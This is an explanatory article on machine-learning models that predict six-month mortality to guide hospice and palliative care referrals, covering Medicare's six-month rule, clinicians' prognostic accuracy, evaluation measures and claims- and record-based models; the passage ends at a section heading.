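# Machine-learning prediction of six-month mortality for hospice and end-of-life care decisions

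## Hospice, the six-month rule and the difficulty of predicting death

Machine-learning prediction of six-month mortality uses a statistical model, fitted to the records of past patients, to estimate how likely a person is to die within six months. In the United States, the six-month horizon comes from Medicare, the public insurer for older people, which pays for hospice only when doctors expect the patient to live six months or less. Doctors find this hard to predict. Many patients enter hospice only in their last few days, and nearly half of those who die never enter it. Hospitals and insurers use the models to identify such patients earlier, so that a clinician can ask what they want from the time they have left. The patient and family still decide whether to choose hospice, and doctors still have to certify the prognosis.

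### What hospice offers and what patients give up

Hospice is comfort-focused care for people who are likely to die soon. Under the Medicare benefit, a hospice sends nurses, aides, social workers, doctors and therapists to the patient and supplies drugs and equipment for symptoms. It also arranges short inpatient stays when symptoms become hard to control or a family carer needs rest, and it supports the family after the death. MedPAC's *Hospice services* (2026), a chapter from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment, reports that more than 1.8 million people used the benefit in 2024, at a cost of $28.3 billion. Most receive their care at home. Staff visited an average of 3.9 times a week, for a little under an hour each, so family or nursing home staff do most of the daily work.

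In return, the patient gives up Medicare coverage of other treatment for the terminal illness. Medicare still pays for unrelated conditions, and the patient can leave hospice at any time. The hospice receives a flat daily payment and must cover the whole cost of care for the terminal illness, including expensive treatments. In its June report, MedPAC (2026) looked at patients for whom this trade-off is especially hard. Among people with end-stage kidney disease who enrolled in hospice and died in 2019, only 12% had dialysis that Medicare paid for separately, presumably because the hospice and the dialysis facility considered it unrelated to the terminal condition. Only 31.4% of kidney patients who died in 2024 had used hospice, compared with 52.9% of all Medicare beneficiaries who died. People with blood cancer used hospice less, and for shorter periods, than people with other cancers, and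 those who depended on transfusions had shorter stays than those who did not. Few cancer patients received chemotherapy in hospice.

Palliative care and hospice both deal with symptoms, distress and hard decisions, and people often confuse the two. But a patient can receive palliative care at any stage of a serious illness, alongside treatment meant to cure, and without anyone certifying how long they will live. Hospice suits a narrower group, which *Hospice (PDQ®)*, a US National Cancer Institute summary for clinicians, describes as patients who want comfort and wish to forgo life-prolonging treatment, though they need not sign a do-not-resuscitate order. A prediction that a patient may die soon can therefore lead to palliative care without raising the question of hospice.

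### The six-month rule

Congress added hospice to Medicare in 1983, believing that it would cost less than conventional care at the end of life. Research since then has given mixed answers on whether it does, according to MedPAC. The statute defines a terminally ill person as one with a life expectancy of six months or less. A regulation of December 1990 added the phrase "if the illness runs its normal course", according to the Federal Register (2005). The phrase makes the forecast conditional, so a patient's outliving it does not prove that the doctor was wrong to certify them. Neither the statute nor the regulation states how probable death must be, as *Defining the "Terminally Ill"* pointed out in the 1990s.

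The current regulation, eCFR's *Certification of terminal illness*, requires a written statement that the patient's life expectancy is "6 months or less if the terminal illness runs its normal course". For the first period, a hospice doctor must sign, as must the patient's attending physician if there is one. They rely on clinical judgement. Supporting clinical information must go into the record, and the doctor must write a short account of the findings specific to the patient, without check boxes or stock language. A model's output might support this account but probably could not replace it.

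The first certification lasts up to 90 days. A hospice doctor can then renew it for another 90 days, and after that for an unlimited number of 60-day periods, each time certifying that the patient probably has six months or less to live. From the third period onward, a hospice doctor or nurse practitioner must also see the patient in the 30 days before each renewal, and the written account must explain how the visit's findings support the prognosis. A patient can stay in hospice for years if the outlook remains poor at every renewal. A patient who stabilises may be discharged from hospice alive, which is called live discharge.

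### Short stays and late enrolment

The six-month rule allows for months of care, but most patients get far less. Among Medicare patients who died in 2024 after using hospice, the median stay was 19 days, and a quarter had five days or fewer. The mean was 99.6 days because a minority had very long stays, with one in ten staying at least 291 days.

Figures for fiscal 2025 from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, are similar. CMS's *Hospice Monitoring Report* (2026) covers everyone whose hospice care ended that year, by death or discharge. Of these people, 20.4% had spent one to four days in hospice over their lifetime, down from 23.0% in 2021. Another 16.4% had spent five to ten days, and 17.6% had spent 181 days or more. Since 2021, the share of all Medicare deaths that took place in hospice has risen from 47.7% to 53.8%.

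A three-day hospice stay leaves little time to adjust drugs, install a bed or teach a family member to give morphine, which is why it would help to identify patients earlier. But better prediction would help fewer patients than the figures on short stays suggest. Some people die quickly of an illness nobody could have foreseen. Others know they are dying and choose to continue treatment until the last week. The statistics do not separate these patients from those whose doctors did not expect them to die, or expected it and did not tell them.

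*Understanding the Utility of Less Than Six-Month Prognosis Using Administrative Data* examined 20,397 US nursing-home residents with cancer who had died. Staff had recorded a prognosis of less than six months for only 2,205 of them, about 11%. Of that group, 78.9% entered hospice, compared with 52.3% of the rest. Among those who enrolled, the median time from entry to death was 40 days for residents with the recorded prognosis and 12 days for the others. The recorded prognosis may not have caused these differences, since staff may well have written it down because the family was already talking about hospice.

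### How well doctors predict survival

In the best-known test of doctors' forecasts, *Extent and Determinants of Error in Doctors' Prognoses in Terminally Ill Patients* (2000), Christakis and Lamont followed patients entering five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago. According to UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), the researchers telephoned the referring doctor as soon as they heard of a new patient and asked for a best guess at how long that patient would live. The 343 doctors gave estimates for 468 patients, whose median survival was 24 days. Counting a guess as accurate if it fell within a third of the actual survival time, 20% were accurate, 63% too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic. Overall, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3, and 55% of patients lived less than half as long as predicted. Doctors who had known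 their patients longer made less accurate predictions.

These results do not quite show that doctors cannot apply the six-month rule, though they are often quoted as proof of it. Every patient in the study was already entering hospice, and a doctor who predicted four months for someone who lived 24 days badly overestimated the survival time but was still right that the patient had less than six months to live. The study does show why referrals come late, since a doctor who believes a patient has four months left sees no hurry to refer.

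How doctors are asked for a prognosis also matters. SUPPORT, a large US study of seriously ill hospital patients around 1990, asked doctors for the chance that a patient would survive two and six months. A commentary published by CancerNetwork compared their answers with a statistical model's estimates, which is a weaker test than comparing them with actual deaths, and found errors in both directions with no evident bias towards optimism. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005) asked cancer specialists to estimate, for each patient, how long the worst-off 10%, the middle and the best-off 10% of similar patients would live. The ranges matched actual survival well, with one patient in ten dying sooner than the worst-case estimate. Doctors therefore seem to know more about a patient's prospects than a single estimate in months conveys.

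*A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) covered 42 studies. When clinicians chose from a list of time spans, they picked the right one between 23% and 78% of the time, depending on the study, and no profession or level of experience was consistently more accurate. A later synthesis, *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*, found no improvement from the oldest of these studies to the newest.

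*Accuracy of clinical predictions of prognosis at the end-of-life* (Orlovic, Droney and colleagues, 2023) used the largest data set, comparing clinicians' forecasts with survival for 98,187 people in a London register of care plans. Forecasts of "days" were right 74% of the time, and forecasts of a year or more 83%. Clinicians were least accurate when they predicted "weeks" or "months", at 32% for each. The researchers had to set the boundaries themselves, and they took "months" to mean 60 days to a year, a range that includes the six-month limit for hospice. Of the patients given "months", 30% died sooner and 37% lived longer. In that group, 23% of people with cancer lived at least a year, compared with about half of those with heart disease and 54% of those with dementia or frailty.

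### Measuring a prediction

A doctor's intuition, a checklist and a computer model can all fail in the same ways, and the same few measures can be used to evaluate each. Many of the models use claims data, the bills that hospitals, doctors and suppliers send to an insurer. Claims show diagnoses, visits, procedures and equipment, but usually not test results or notes. The model uses these records to calculate a predicted risk, its estimate of the probability that the person will die within the stated period. Whoever runs the model chooses a threshold, and the model flags patients whose risk reaches it by notifying the clinician.

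Suppose a model gives ten patients the risks below, and the clinic sets the threshold at 40%.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Flag | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Yes | Died |
| B | 60% | Yes | Alive |
| C | 50% | Yes | Died |
| D | 40% | Yes | Alive |
| E | 30% | No | Died |
| F | 20% | No | Alive |
| G | 10% | No | Alive |
| H | 10% | No | Alive |
| I | 5% | No | Alive |
| J | 5% | No | Alive |

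B and D are false alarms, because the model flagged them and they lived. E is a missed death. Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model flagged, here two of three, or 67%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who died, here two of four, or 50%.

Unlike the previous two figures, the AUC ("area under the curve") uses the order of the risks within each group. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Three deaths and seven survivors make 21 pairs. A ranks above all seven survivors, C above six and E above five, so the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. By a common rule of thumb, 0.7 is acceptable and 0.8 is excellent.

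A model is well calibrated if its percentages are accurate, so that about 20% of people given a 20% risk die. The ten risks add up to three expected deaths, and three people died, but a group this small can't show more about calibration than that. A model can have a good AUC and still be poorly calibrated. If every risk were halved, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the expected number of deaths would fall to one and a half, and nobody would be flagged at a threshold of 40%.

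Doctors' predictions of death can have high positive predictive value but low sensitivity. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, which covered 1,833 people with incurable cancer, 77% of the patients whom doctors expected to die within a week did so, but the doctors had predicted only 37% of the deaths that occurred in that time. They mostly predicted death within a week when they were sure of it. Some clinicians identify more patients with the "surprise question", in which they ask themselves whether they would be surprised if the patient died within a year. When they answer no, 37.1% of patients die within the period, according to a pooled estimate in *Timely community palliative and end-of-life care*. Clinicians who give probabilities rank patients fairly well, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.78 in the four such studies that White and colleagues found. A model with an AUC in this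 range is better than chance but not necessarily better than a doctor.

### The older hospice criteria

In the 1990s the National Hospice Organization, the hospices' trade body, drew up guidelines for judging when patients with diseases other than cancer had six months or less to live. Researchers tested rules based on these guidelines with data from 2,607 patients who had been hospitalised for advanced lung disease, heart failure or end-stage liver disease at one of five US medical centres and discharged alive. A quarter of these patients died within six months.

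The broadest version of the rules selected 923 patients, of whom 30% died within six months, compared with the 25% expected from random selection. Its sensitivity was 41.7%, so it missed more than half of the deaths. Tightening the rules slightly reduced the proportion of false alarms but meant missing far more deaths. The strictest version selected 19 patients, just over half of whom were still alive at six months, and caught 1.4% of the deaths.

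The course of these diseases explains part of the failure. Patients with heart failure can live for years, recovering from crises until one kills them. *Prognoses of Seriously Ill Hospitalized Patients on the Days Before Death* used the SUPPORT data to work backwards from each death. On the day before death, the median predicted chance of living another two months was 62% for patients with heart failure and 17% for those with lung cancer. The 62% estimate was not necessarily wrong, because the study looked only at patients who died, including those who had been likely to live. But even a careful estimate can look reassuring the day before a patient dies.

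Predicting death is harder still in dementia, because the decline is so slow. According to *Prognostic indicators of 6-month mortality in elderly people with advanced dementia*, the hospice guidelines required both medical complications and a severity beyond stage 7c on a scale called FAST, roughly the point at which a person can no longer walk unaided. In *Estimating prognosis for nursing home residents with advanced dementia*, stage 7c on its own had an AUC of 0.51, about the same as chance. *Prediction of 6-month survival of nursing home residents with advanced dementia* (2010) tested the full guidelines on 606 residents of 21 Boston nursing homes, 111 of whom died within six months. The guidelines did little better, with an AUC of 0.55 and a sensitivity of 20%. ADEPT, a 12-item score built for the purpose, reached an AUC of 0.67. The researchers called that modest and concluded that patients'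 goals, rather than their estimated life expectancy, should guide their care.

Death within six months is still hard to predict for people with dementia. In *Determining six-month prognosis among people with dementia living in care homes*, West, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) found 11 prognostic tools in 13 studies, only three of which had a low risk of bias. Two tools had an AUC above 0.70 when their developers first tested them, but neither exceeded 0.70 in later tests on other residents.

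Prognostic scores can still identify dying patients whom clinicians expect to live longer, at least in the last weeks of life. In *Combined Use of Clinician Prediction of Survival and the Palliative Prognostic Index*, doctors had expected 69 of 113 cancer patients who died in hospital to live more than three weeks. The index, a short bedside score, had rated 40 of those 69 as high risk, and 32 of the 40 died within 21 days. The numbers are small and the analysis was exploratory.

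### Why hospice patients are a poor guide to everyone else

One result looks surprisingly good by comparison. *Can hospices predict which patients will die within six months?* (2014) found that 118,532 of 126,620 patients admitted to ten hospices (93.6%) died within six months. That figure alone doesn't show that the six-month forecast is nearly solved.

But someone had already thought these patients were dying, they or their families had agreed to hospice, and doctors had certified the prognosis. In a group selected this way, a rule that predicts death within six months for everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and a positive predictive value of 93.6%, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives every patient the same prediction. The same rule would be wrong for roughly 98 in every 100 people across the whole of Medicare, where about 2.5 million of more than 60 million people die each year.

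The researchers instead wanted to know which hospice patients might live long enough to lose their eligibility. They found some groups with a lower risk of death but could not estimate that risk precisely. For stroke patients who scored 50 on a 100-point scale of physical function, the estimated chance of dying within six months was 39.4%, with an uncertainty range of 13.9% to 72.5%. Even the 93.6% figure for hospice as a whole may not be typical. In CMS figures for fiscal 2025, at least 17.6% of patients had lived more than six months after first enrolling, since they had spent longer than that in hospice care.

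The ten hospices' records also leave out everyone who died without hospice, whom an early-warning model is supposed to find. They do not include the far larger number of people with the same diagnoses who went on living. A model trained without data on either group could not learn to tell them apart.

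## Choosing what to predict and building a model from insurance claims

### Death as a stand-in for need

Clinicians who want to reach patients earlier are looking for needs such as untreated pain, a family that cannot cope, or a treatment plan the patient might refuse if someone explained the odds. Insurers and hospitals don't reliably record these needs, but they do record deaths. Medicare takes death dates from claims, families and benefit records and validates more than 99% of them, according to Berg and Gurley's *Development and validation of 15-month mortality prediction models* (2019). A model learns from past patients whose outcomes were recorded, so most builders predict death as a proxy for these needs.

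Avati, Jung and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning*, tested this substitution on a small scale. They had trained a model on Stanford hospital records to predict death in the next 3 to 12 months, so that the palliative care team could approach patients without waiting for a referral. The team then read the charts of 50 patients picked at random from the highest-risk group, in which about nine in ten had died within the year. It judged that all 50 were suitable for referral on the day of the prediction, including those who lived for more than a year. One such survivor described in the paper had a predicted risk of 91% and rectal cancer that had spread to the liver. A patient who outlives the model's prediction can therefore still be a good referral. But the team reviewed only patients with a high predicted risk, so its review can't show how many patients with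 a low predicted risk needed palliative care just as much.

The proxy did less well in *Clinician-Identified Health Characteristics and Palliative Care Eligibility* (2025), a study of a New York Medicare Advantage plan (a private plan that provides Medicare coverage). Every month the plan runs a model that estimates each member's risk of dying within 12 months. Palliative care staff then assess flagged members who have also had a triggering event. Staff found the member eligible for the plan's palliative care programme in 49% of 343 assessments. A higher predicted risk did not make eligibility more likely, which may be partly because everyone assessed was already at high risk, so predicted risk varied little. After adjustment for predicted risk and other factors, the odds of eligibility were 54% lower for members with dementia. The study interprets this as a probable oversight by clinicians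 rather than evidence of lesser need.

Stanford's clinicians judged whether a referral would be appropriate, while the New York clinicians had to decide who qualified for a particular programme. The New York members were also 88 years old on average, and the model may have flagged some of them mainly because of their age.

Predicting death misses some people who need palliative care, however accurate the model is. Someone with severe nerve pain and ten years to live should get a low predicted risk. People with dementia may need help with eating, distress and decisions for years, and for most of that time their chance of dying within six months is low. Researchers have also studied them little. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies and found 52 on cancer and five on dementia. Twenty of the 121 dealt mainly with symptoms or with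 grouping patients by their problems, which is closer to predicting need, but 51 predicted mortality or survival.

### How far ahead to look

Death is a better prediction target for hospice than for palliative care, because Medicare bases hospice eligibility on life expectancy. Model builders must still choose how far ahead to predict. In the studies that Zaidi and colleagues reviewed, horizons ranged from a few hours to 15 months, with six months and one year the most common. A 30-day forecast can help a hospital team decide what to do during an admission, but it leaves little time to arrange anything else. Avati and colleagues excluded horizons under three months because palliative care takes time to set up. They stopped at 12 months because longer forecasts are harder to make and the palliative care team had too few staff to see patients with less immediate needs. Berg and Gurley used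 a 15-month horizon. They cite evidence that almost half of people who die have high medical spending throughout their last year, and argue that planning should start before the final few months.

The risk of dying within one period cannot be converted directly into the risk for another. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of dying within a year. One has just left intensive care, and most of the risk falls in the next two months. The other is slowly growing frailer, and the risk is spread over the whole year. Their six-month risks could be 55% and 25%, so a 12-month model cannot show which of them meets the six-month rule.

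The rule concerns life expectancy if the terminal illness runs its normal course, but even a six-month model usually predicts death from any cause under the care that similar patients received. A patient with kidney failure may have a modest predicted risk because dialysis keeps most such patients alive, yet might die within weeks of stopping it. A fatal fall counts as a death in the training data even if the person had no terminal illness. The model also cannot estimate how long a patient would live after giving up treatment for hospice, since many of the people in its data who stopped treatment did so because they were already dying.

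### A worked case: Medicare claims from 2010

*Short-term Mortality Prediction for Elderly Patients Using Medicare Claims Data* (Makar, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts six-month mortality using only claims and basic facts about each person. The study first appeared in 2015 and its methods are no longer new, but anyone building a claims model still has to make the same decisions.

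The study used a nationally representative 5% sample of people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays the bills directly, and kept those over 65 in the continental United States. The index date, 1 July 2010, was deliberately arbitrary, because a hospital or insurer has to make predictions on an ordinary day, without knowing how close anyone is to death. The model could use claims from the year before that date to predict death in the six months after it.

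The researchers excluded anyone enrolled in hospice on the index date, since a doctor had already recognised that those patients were dying. Other studies make similar exclusions. For example, *Development and Validation of a Prediction Model for Six-Month Survival* (Huang, Dionne and colleagues, 2024), a study of people in assisted living, left out everyone with any history of hospice. However, a hospice claim is a weaker predictor of death than one might expect. Berg and Gurley found that, among people who were alive at the end of 2014 and had a hospice claim from the previous 120 days, only about 64% died in the next 15 months. A much larger share of patients die within six months of entering hospice. The figures differ because a count on a single day misses most of the patients who die within a week or two of entering, but includes nearly all of those who stay for a year.

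Makar and colleagues formed four groups from the remaining people, based on the diagnoses in their past year's claims: heart failure, dementia, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease) and tumours of any kind. One person could belong to several groups. They drew 20,000 people at random from each group and set aside 10,000 of them for testing. They used half of the other 10,000 to fit the model and half to adjust its settings.

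### Turning bills into variables

Claims consist of dates and codes, but a model needs a fixed list of numbers for each patient, so someone has to choose what those numbers represent. For comparison, Makar and colleagues started with an existing score that a review had judged the best available for claims data. It used age, sex and 20 yes-or-no entries for conditions such as heart failure, kidney failure and cancer that had spread. An entry was yes if the condition appeared on any claim during the year.

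A yes-or-no entry for a disease doesn't show whether it is getting worse or under control. The researchers therefore replaced each entry with two counts of the visits and hospital or nursing stays involving the condition, one for the three months before the index date and one for the nine months before that.

| | Heart failure in the past year? | Visits 3 to 12 months before | Visits in the last 3 months |
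|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Patient 2 | Yes | 7 | 0 |

The older score treats these patients as identical. With the counts, a model can detect that Patient 1 is seeing doctors far more often than before and that Patient 2's crisis seems to have passed. The researchers chose three months as the dividing line after noticing that the number of diagnoses rose sharply about three months before death. They later tried 11 alternatives, and dividing the year one month before the index date worked slightly better for three of the four groups. None of the alternatives raised the AUC by more than 0.004.

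The researchers also wanted a measure of function, meaning how well a person can walk, wash, eat and live without help. Doctors have long known that function is one of the best guides to survival, but insurance claims don't record it, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. They counted claims for walkers and canes, wheelchairs, hospital beds and home oxygen. They also counted vague diagnosis codes, such as general muscle weakness and "failure to thrive", that doctors use when a patient is declining without one clear cause. They added days in hospital, days of home health care, and clinic and emergency visits, again for both periods. The richer set also included race and income, which raises questions of fairness.

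More recent work supports using equipment and services as a rough proxy for function. In *Use of Claims Data to Screen for Functional Limitations Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, Mathews, Martino and colleagues (2026) linked claims to survey answers from 67,596 people about their health and their ability to do everyday tasks such as walking and running errands. They then built a model that predicts limitations from the claims alone. Of the people the model identified as limited, 80.4% were. When applied to everyone in traditional Medicare, it identified about 12% as limited. The 80.4% figure does not measure how many limited people the model missed, and the researchers propose following up its results with a survey.

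### Growing a random forest

Makar and colleagues compared several ways of making a prediction from the variables, and the random forest did best. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether the person spent more than four days in hospital in the last three months and, if so, whether there was a claim for home oxygen. At each step, the fitting program picks the question that best separates survivors from patients who died.

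A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its sample. If three people with wheelchairs happened to survive, the tree may associate wheelchairs with survival. The forest reduces this problem by combining the predictions of many different trees, here 1,000. Each tree is built from a different random draw of patients, and only a random selection of the variables is available at each split. The trees therefore make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. If 700 of the 1,000 trees classify a patient as likely to die, the patient's score is 0.7.

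Another difficulty was that deaths were rare. In the tumour group, only 4.7% of the development sample died within six months, or roughly 235 of the 5,000 people used for fitting, so a model could be right more than 95% of the time by predicting that everyone would live. The researchers therefore used balanced sampling, which gives each tree equal numbers of people who died and people who survived. This helps the trees find what distinguishes the two groups, but it makes the forest's scores much too high to read as probabilities until they are corrected for the real death rate.

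### What the richer variables added

In the tumour group, the random forest had an AUC of 0.774 with the traditional variables and 0.826 with the richer ones. The best method with the traditional variables was the lasso, at 0.780. The lasso is a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful variables. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, adds up weighted factors. Giving the lasso the richer variables raised its AUC to 0.810, and switching to the random forest raised the AUC to 0.826. About two thirds of the improvement over the best model with traditional variables therefore came from the richer variables, and one third came from the newer method.

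Adding variables made ordinary logistic regression worse. Its score fell from 0.727 to 0.563 in the paper's table, not far above guessing, although the paper states that every method improved. A few hundred deaths were probably too few to set reliable weights for more than a hundred overlapping variables.

The forest's results differed a good deal between diseases.

| Group | Died within six months (test sample) | AUC with richer variables |
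|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 4.4% | 0.826 |
| COPD | 4.8% | 0.811 |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 0.752 |
| Dementia | 9.7% | 0.715 |

The AUCs were higher for diseases with fewer deaths, even though the model had less to learn from. To find out why, Makar and colleagues counted the different diagnoses on each patient's claims each month and compared patients who later died with those who did not. Among people with tumours, the two groups' counts differed widely, and the number of diagnoses rose as death approached. The gap was smaller for COPD, smaller again for heart failure and smallest for dementia, the same order as the AUCs.

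Four groups are not many to base a rule on, but the explanation is plausible. The tumour group probably included both people with a small, treated cancer and people whose cancer had spread, and the two are easy to tell apart. Someone with advanced dementia may decline for years without a new diagnosis or a hospital stay, and their bills before the last six months of life can look much like those from the year before.

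The study reports little about performance beyond AUCs. It does not show what share of flagged patients would have died at any threshold, which a clinic would need to know before using the model.

### Later claims models

Berg and Gurley later used a much larger dataset, claims for 2.7 million Medicare beneficiaries of all ages, to test 11 models of death within 15 months. Logistic regression with all 568 variables did best, with an AUC of 0.798. A neural network, which is a more flexible method, scored 0.795. Ordinary logistic regression had failed with the richer variables in the 2010 data, but here it was trained on about 1.36 million people and could handle a long list of variables. The models that relied on age, sex and a standard list of diagnoses reached only 0.713 to 0.734, so the choice of variables again made more difference than a more elaborate method. The data had no pharmacy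 claims, so the models could not use prescriptions.

Bowers, Drake and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Patient Mortality for Earlier Palliative Care Identification in Medicare Advantage Plans*, used data that did include prescriptions, covering 318,774 members of plans run by the insurer Cigna. Of these members, 3.9% died in the year the model was predicting. The model used gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree is built to correct the errors left by the trees before it, and variables were added in stages. With age, sex and five signs of high-risk care, the AUC was 0.736. Adding 892 variables from medical, laboratory and pharmacy claims raised it to 0.834. Adding eight scores for conditions in the member's neighbourhood, such as access to food, raised it to 0.839, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

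The model had an AUC of 0.839, but it missed most deaths at the threshold the software selected, a predicted risk of 16%. Its sensitivity and positive predictive value at that threshold were both about 30%. It did better among the 1% of members with the highest predicted risk, of whom 44.2% died within the year, compared with a predicted 47.4%.

Claims models have since gone into routine use, but their AUCs have not changed much. The model in *Clinician-Identified Health Characteristics and Palliative Care Eligibility*, which the New York plan runs every month, starts from 3,500 candidate variables and has an AUC of 0.84 for death within 12 months. By disease, the AUC ranges from 0.74 for end-stage kidney disease to 0.83 for cancer. *An Updated Mortality and Community Discharge Prognostic Model for Older Adults*, published in 2026, predicts death within six months of entering a skilled nursing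 facility. Its basic Medicare version has an AUC of 0.747. Adding the standard nursing assessment, which records function directly, raises the AUC to 0.789. This suggests that claims for walkers and weakness codes miss much of the information about function that a nurse can observe.

### Claims compared with medical records

Most researchers in this field now work with medical records instead of claims. Zaidi and colleagues counted 74 studies based mainly on electronic records and 12 based mainly on claims or other administrative data. Records contain test results, blood pressure and doctors' notes, and they are available within hours or days. But a hospital's records usually cover only care within its own system, while an insurer gets a bill from every hospital, clinic and equipment supplier the patient uses.

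*Using Electronic Health Records and Claims Data to Identify High-risk Patients* (Guo, Foraker and colleagues, 2021) compared the two data sources in 59,639 Medicare patients of one health system. The best model was a neural network that processes a patient's events in order and carries information forward from each to the next. Its AUC was 0.94 with records alone, 0.96 with claims alone and 0.97 with both. Claims probably performed better than records because many patients also received care outside that system. This advantage may depend on how far ahead the model predicts. The paper cites a study of 118,510 Israeli patients in which medical records were more useful for short-term outcomes and claims became relatively more useful over longer periods.

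The model behind the 0.97 result predicted whether a patient had died by the end of follow-up, not whether they would die within a stated time. It used each patient's latest 500 events, and the paper describes no index date that cut off the record some months before death. For a patient who died, those events could include the last admission to intensive care. The result is useful for comparing claims with records, but it does not show that a model could identify the same patients six months earlier.

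Avati and colleagues did set an index date. Their neural network used 13,654 variables from the records of 221,284 Stanford patients, and they reported an AUC of 0.93, or 0.87 for patients who were in hospital on that date. Most of the variables were counts of codes in four periods, the last 30 days and three progressively longer ones before that, which extends the separation of recent care from earlier care. But they chose the index dates knowing the outcome. For patients who died, the date was the earliest suitable visit 3 to 12 months before death, with hospital stays preferred. For survivors, it was the latest suitable visit that still left a year of further contact with the hospital. A doctor on a ward cannot choose dates this way, and the choice may have made the two groups easier to separate than in practice.

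### Simulating a patient's future

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the August 2026 version of Curiosity, a model from the medical-record software company Epic Systems. Curiosity represents a patient's chart as a sequence of coded events, such as diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits, and learns to predict the next event from those before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Developers don't have to write a list of variables or train a separate model for each outcome. Unlike the previous version, this one also includes recorded deaths as events.

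To estimate the risk of death, the model generates 60 possible continuations of the patient's chart. The predicted risk is the share in which the patient dies within the prediction period, so 15 deaths in 60 would mean a risk of 25%. The method is coarse for people at low risk. Someone with a true risk of 1% would get an estimate of zero more than half the time.

Some simulations reach the length limit before the end of the horizon. The researchers try several times to extend them and discard any that are still incomplete. This happens more often over long horizons and for patients whose charts record many events. A simulation counts as complete if the patient dies within the horizon, so the patient is still alive in every discarded simulation, and discarding them could raise the estimated risk of death.

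The reported AUCs are 0.821 to 0.848 for death within 3 to 30 days of entering hospice, 0.916 to 0.942 for death within 7 to 30 days of entering hospital, and 0.921 for death within a year of an outpatient visit. There is no reported AUC for six months. The researchers say that several gaps remain before routine clinical use, and that predicting what follows a change in treatment is not the same as estimating what the change would cause.

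### Why the AUCs cannot be ranked

Side by side, the results look like a steady march from 0.7 to above 0.9.

| Model | Patients | Death within | Main data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makar and colleagues | Over 65, with one of four diseases | 6 months | Claims | 0.715–0.826 |
| Berg and Gurley | Medicare, all ages | 15 months | Claims without prescriptions | 0.798 |
| Bowers and colleagues | Medicare Advantage, 65 and over | 1 year | Claims with prescriptions | 0.839 |
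| Avati and colleagues | Stanford patients, all ages | 3–12 months | Medical records | 0.93 |
| Guo and colleagues | Medicare patients of one health system | Follow-up period | Claims and records | 0.97 |
| Nagarathnam and colleagues | Adults entering hospice | 3–30 days | Medical records | 0.821–0.848 |
| Nagarathnam and colleagues | Adults entering hospital | 7–30 days | Medical records | 0.916–0.942 |
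| Nagarathnam and colleagues | Adults after an outpatient visit | 1 year | Medical records | 0.921 |

But an AUC depends on the patients as well as the model, because some pairs of one person who died and one who survived are easier to rank than others. Curiosity's outpatient figure covers everyone aged 18 or over, including people who came for an immunisation or a routine check in pregnancy. In many of the pairs, a very ill old person died and a healthy young one lived, and almost any model would rank those correctly. When Makar and colleagues tested their forest on dementia, by contrast, both people in every pair were over 65 and had dementia.

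In Curiosity's results, the same model predicts death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.942 among people entering hospital and 0.821 among people entering hospice, where nearly everyone is very ill. The difference of 0.121 is more than twice the gain from adding the richer variables to the random forest in the tumour group.

Medicare and Epic also differ in how completely they record deaths. Medicare's death dates are nearly complete. Epic's records reliably include deaths in hospital but can miss a death at home unless someone later reports it, and a patient whose death went unrecorded counts as a survivor. Finding out whether simulated timelines outperform a random forest would require testing both on the same people, from the same index date, with the same death records.

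### What claims leave out

According to Guo and colleagues, bills arrive three to six months late, which is a serious problem for a model that depends on recent changes. The researchers in the 2010 study worked years afterwards, presumably with a complete file that included every visit up to 30 June. An insurer running the same model on 1 July might have full data only up to the winter or early spring. Some or all of Patient 1's seven recent visits, the clearest sign that something was wrong, would be missing. A model may therefore perform worse in use than its published AUC suggests, unless its builders removed the claims that would not yet have arrived.

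Claims also record what was billed, which doesn't always match what was wrong with the patient. Doctors enter a diagnosis code for a disease when they order a test to rule it out, and Makar and colleagues had to adjust for this. Claims also miss anything that wasn't billed, such as a walker borrowed from a neighbour. Bowers and colleagues generally entered a zero when a type of claim was absent, which treats someone who never went to the doctor as not having the disease.

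Some variables reflect doctors' decisions as much as patients' health. In the Cigna model, the sixth most important of the 907 variables was whether the patient had had a cholesterol test. The paper does not explain why, but doctors may order the test mainly for people they expect to live long enough to benefit. For the Stanford survivor with rectal cancer, removing the count of scans lowered the predicted risk by 22 percentage points, while removing the code for the cancer's spread to the liver lowered it by 13. If doctors begin to order tests and scans differently, such a model's predictions can change even if patients' health does not.

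A claim for a cholesterol test, kidney function test, blood count or biopsy shows that a laboratory did the test but not the result. Claims name a disease but often not its stage, so a patient with mild heart failure and one who is breathless at rest can have the same diagnosis code. Pain, nausea and breathlessness appear only if someone enters a code for them.

Claims also don't record what the patient wants. Two people with identical bills get the same predicted risk, even if one would do almost anything to stay out of hospital and the other wants every available treatment. Patients' wishes can also distort the prediction. A patient who has refused chemotherapy and stopped going to appointments generates few bills, so a model that has learned to associate rising numbers of visits with death may underestimate that patient's risk.

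## Checking how far the predictions can be trusted

Published AUCs come from old records whose outcomes the researchers could look up. A hospital that wants to use a model needs to know how it will perform on current patients, whose outcomes are still unknown. Researchers can estimate this better by testing the model on held-out patients, then on patients from a later period, then at another institution, and finally on live records without showing clinicians the predictions. They also need to check calibration, which a good AUC does not guarantee.

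### From held-out patients to live records

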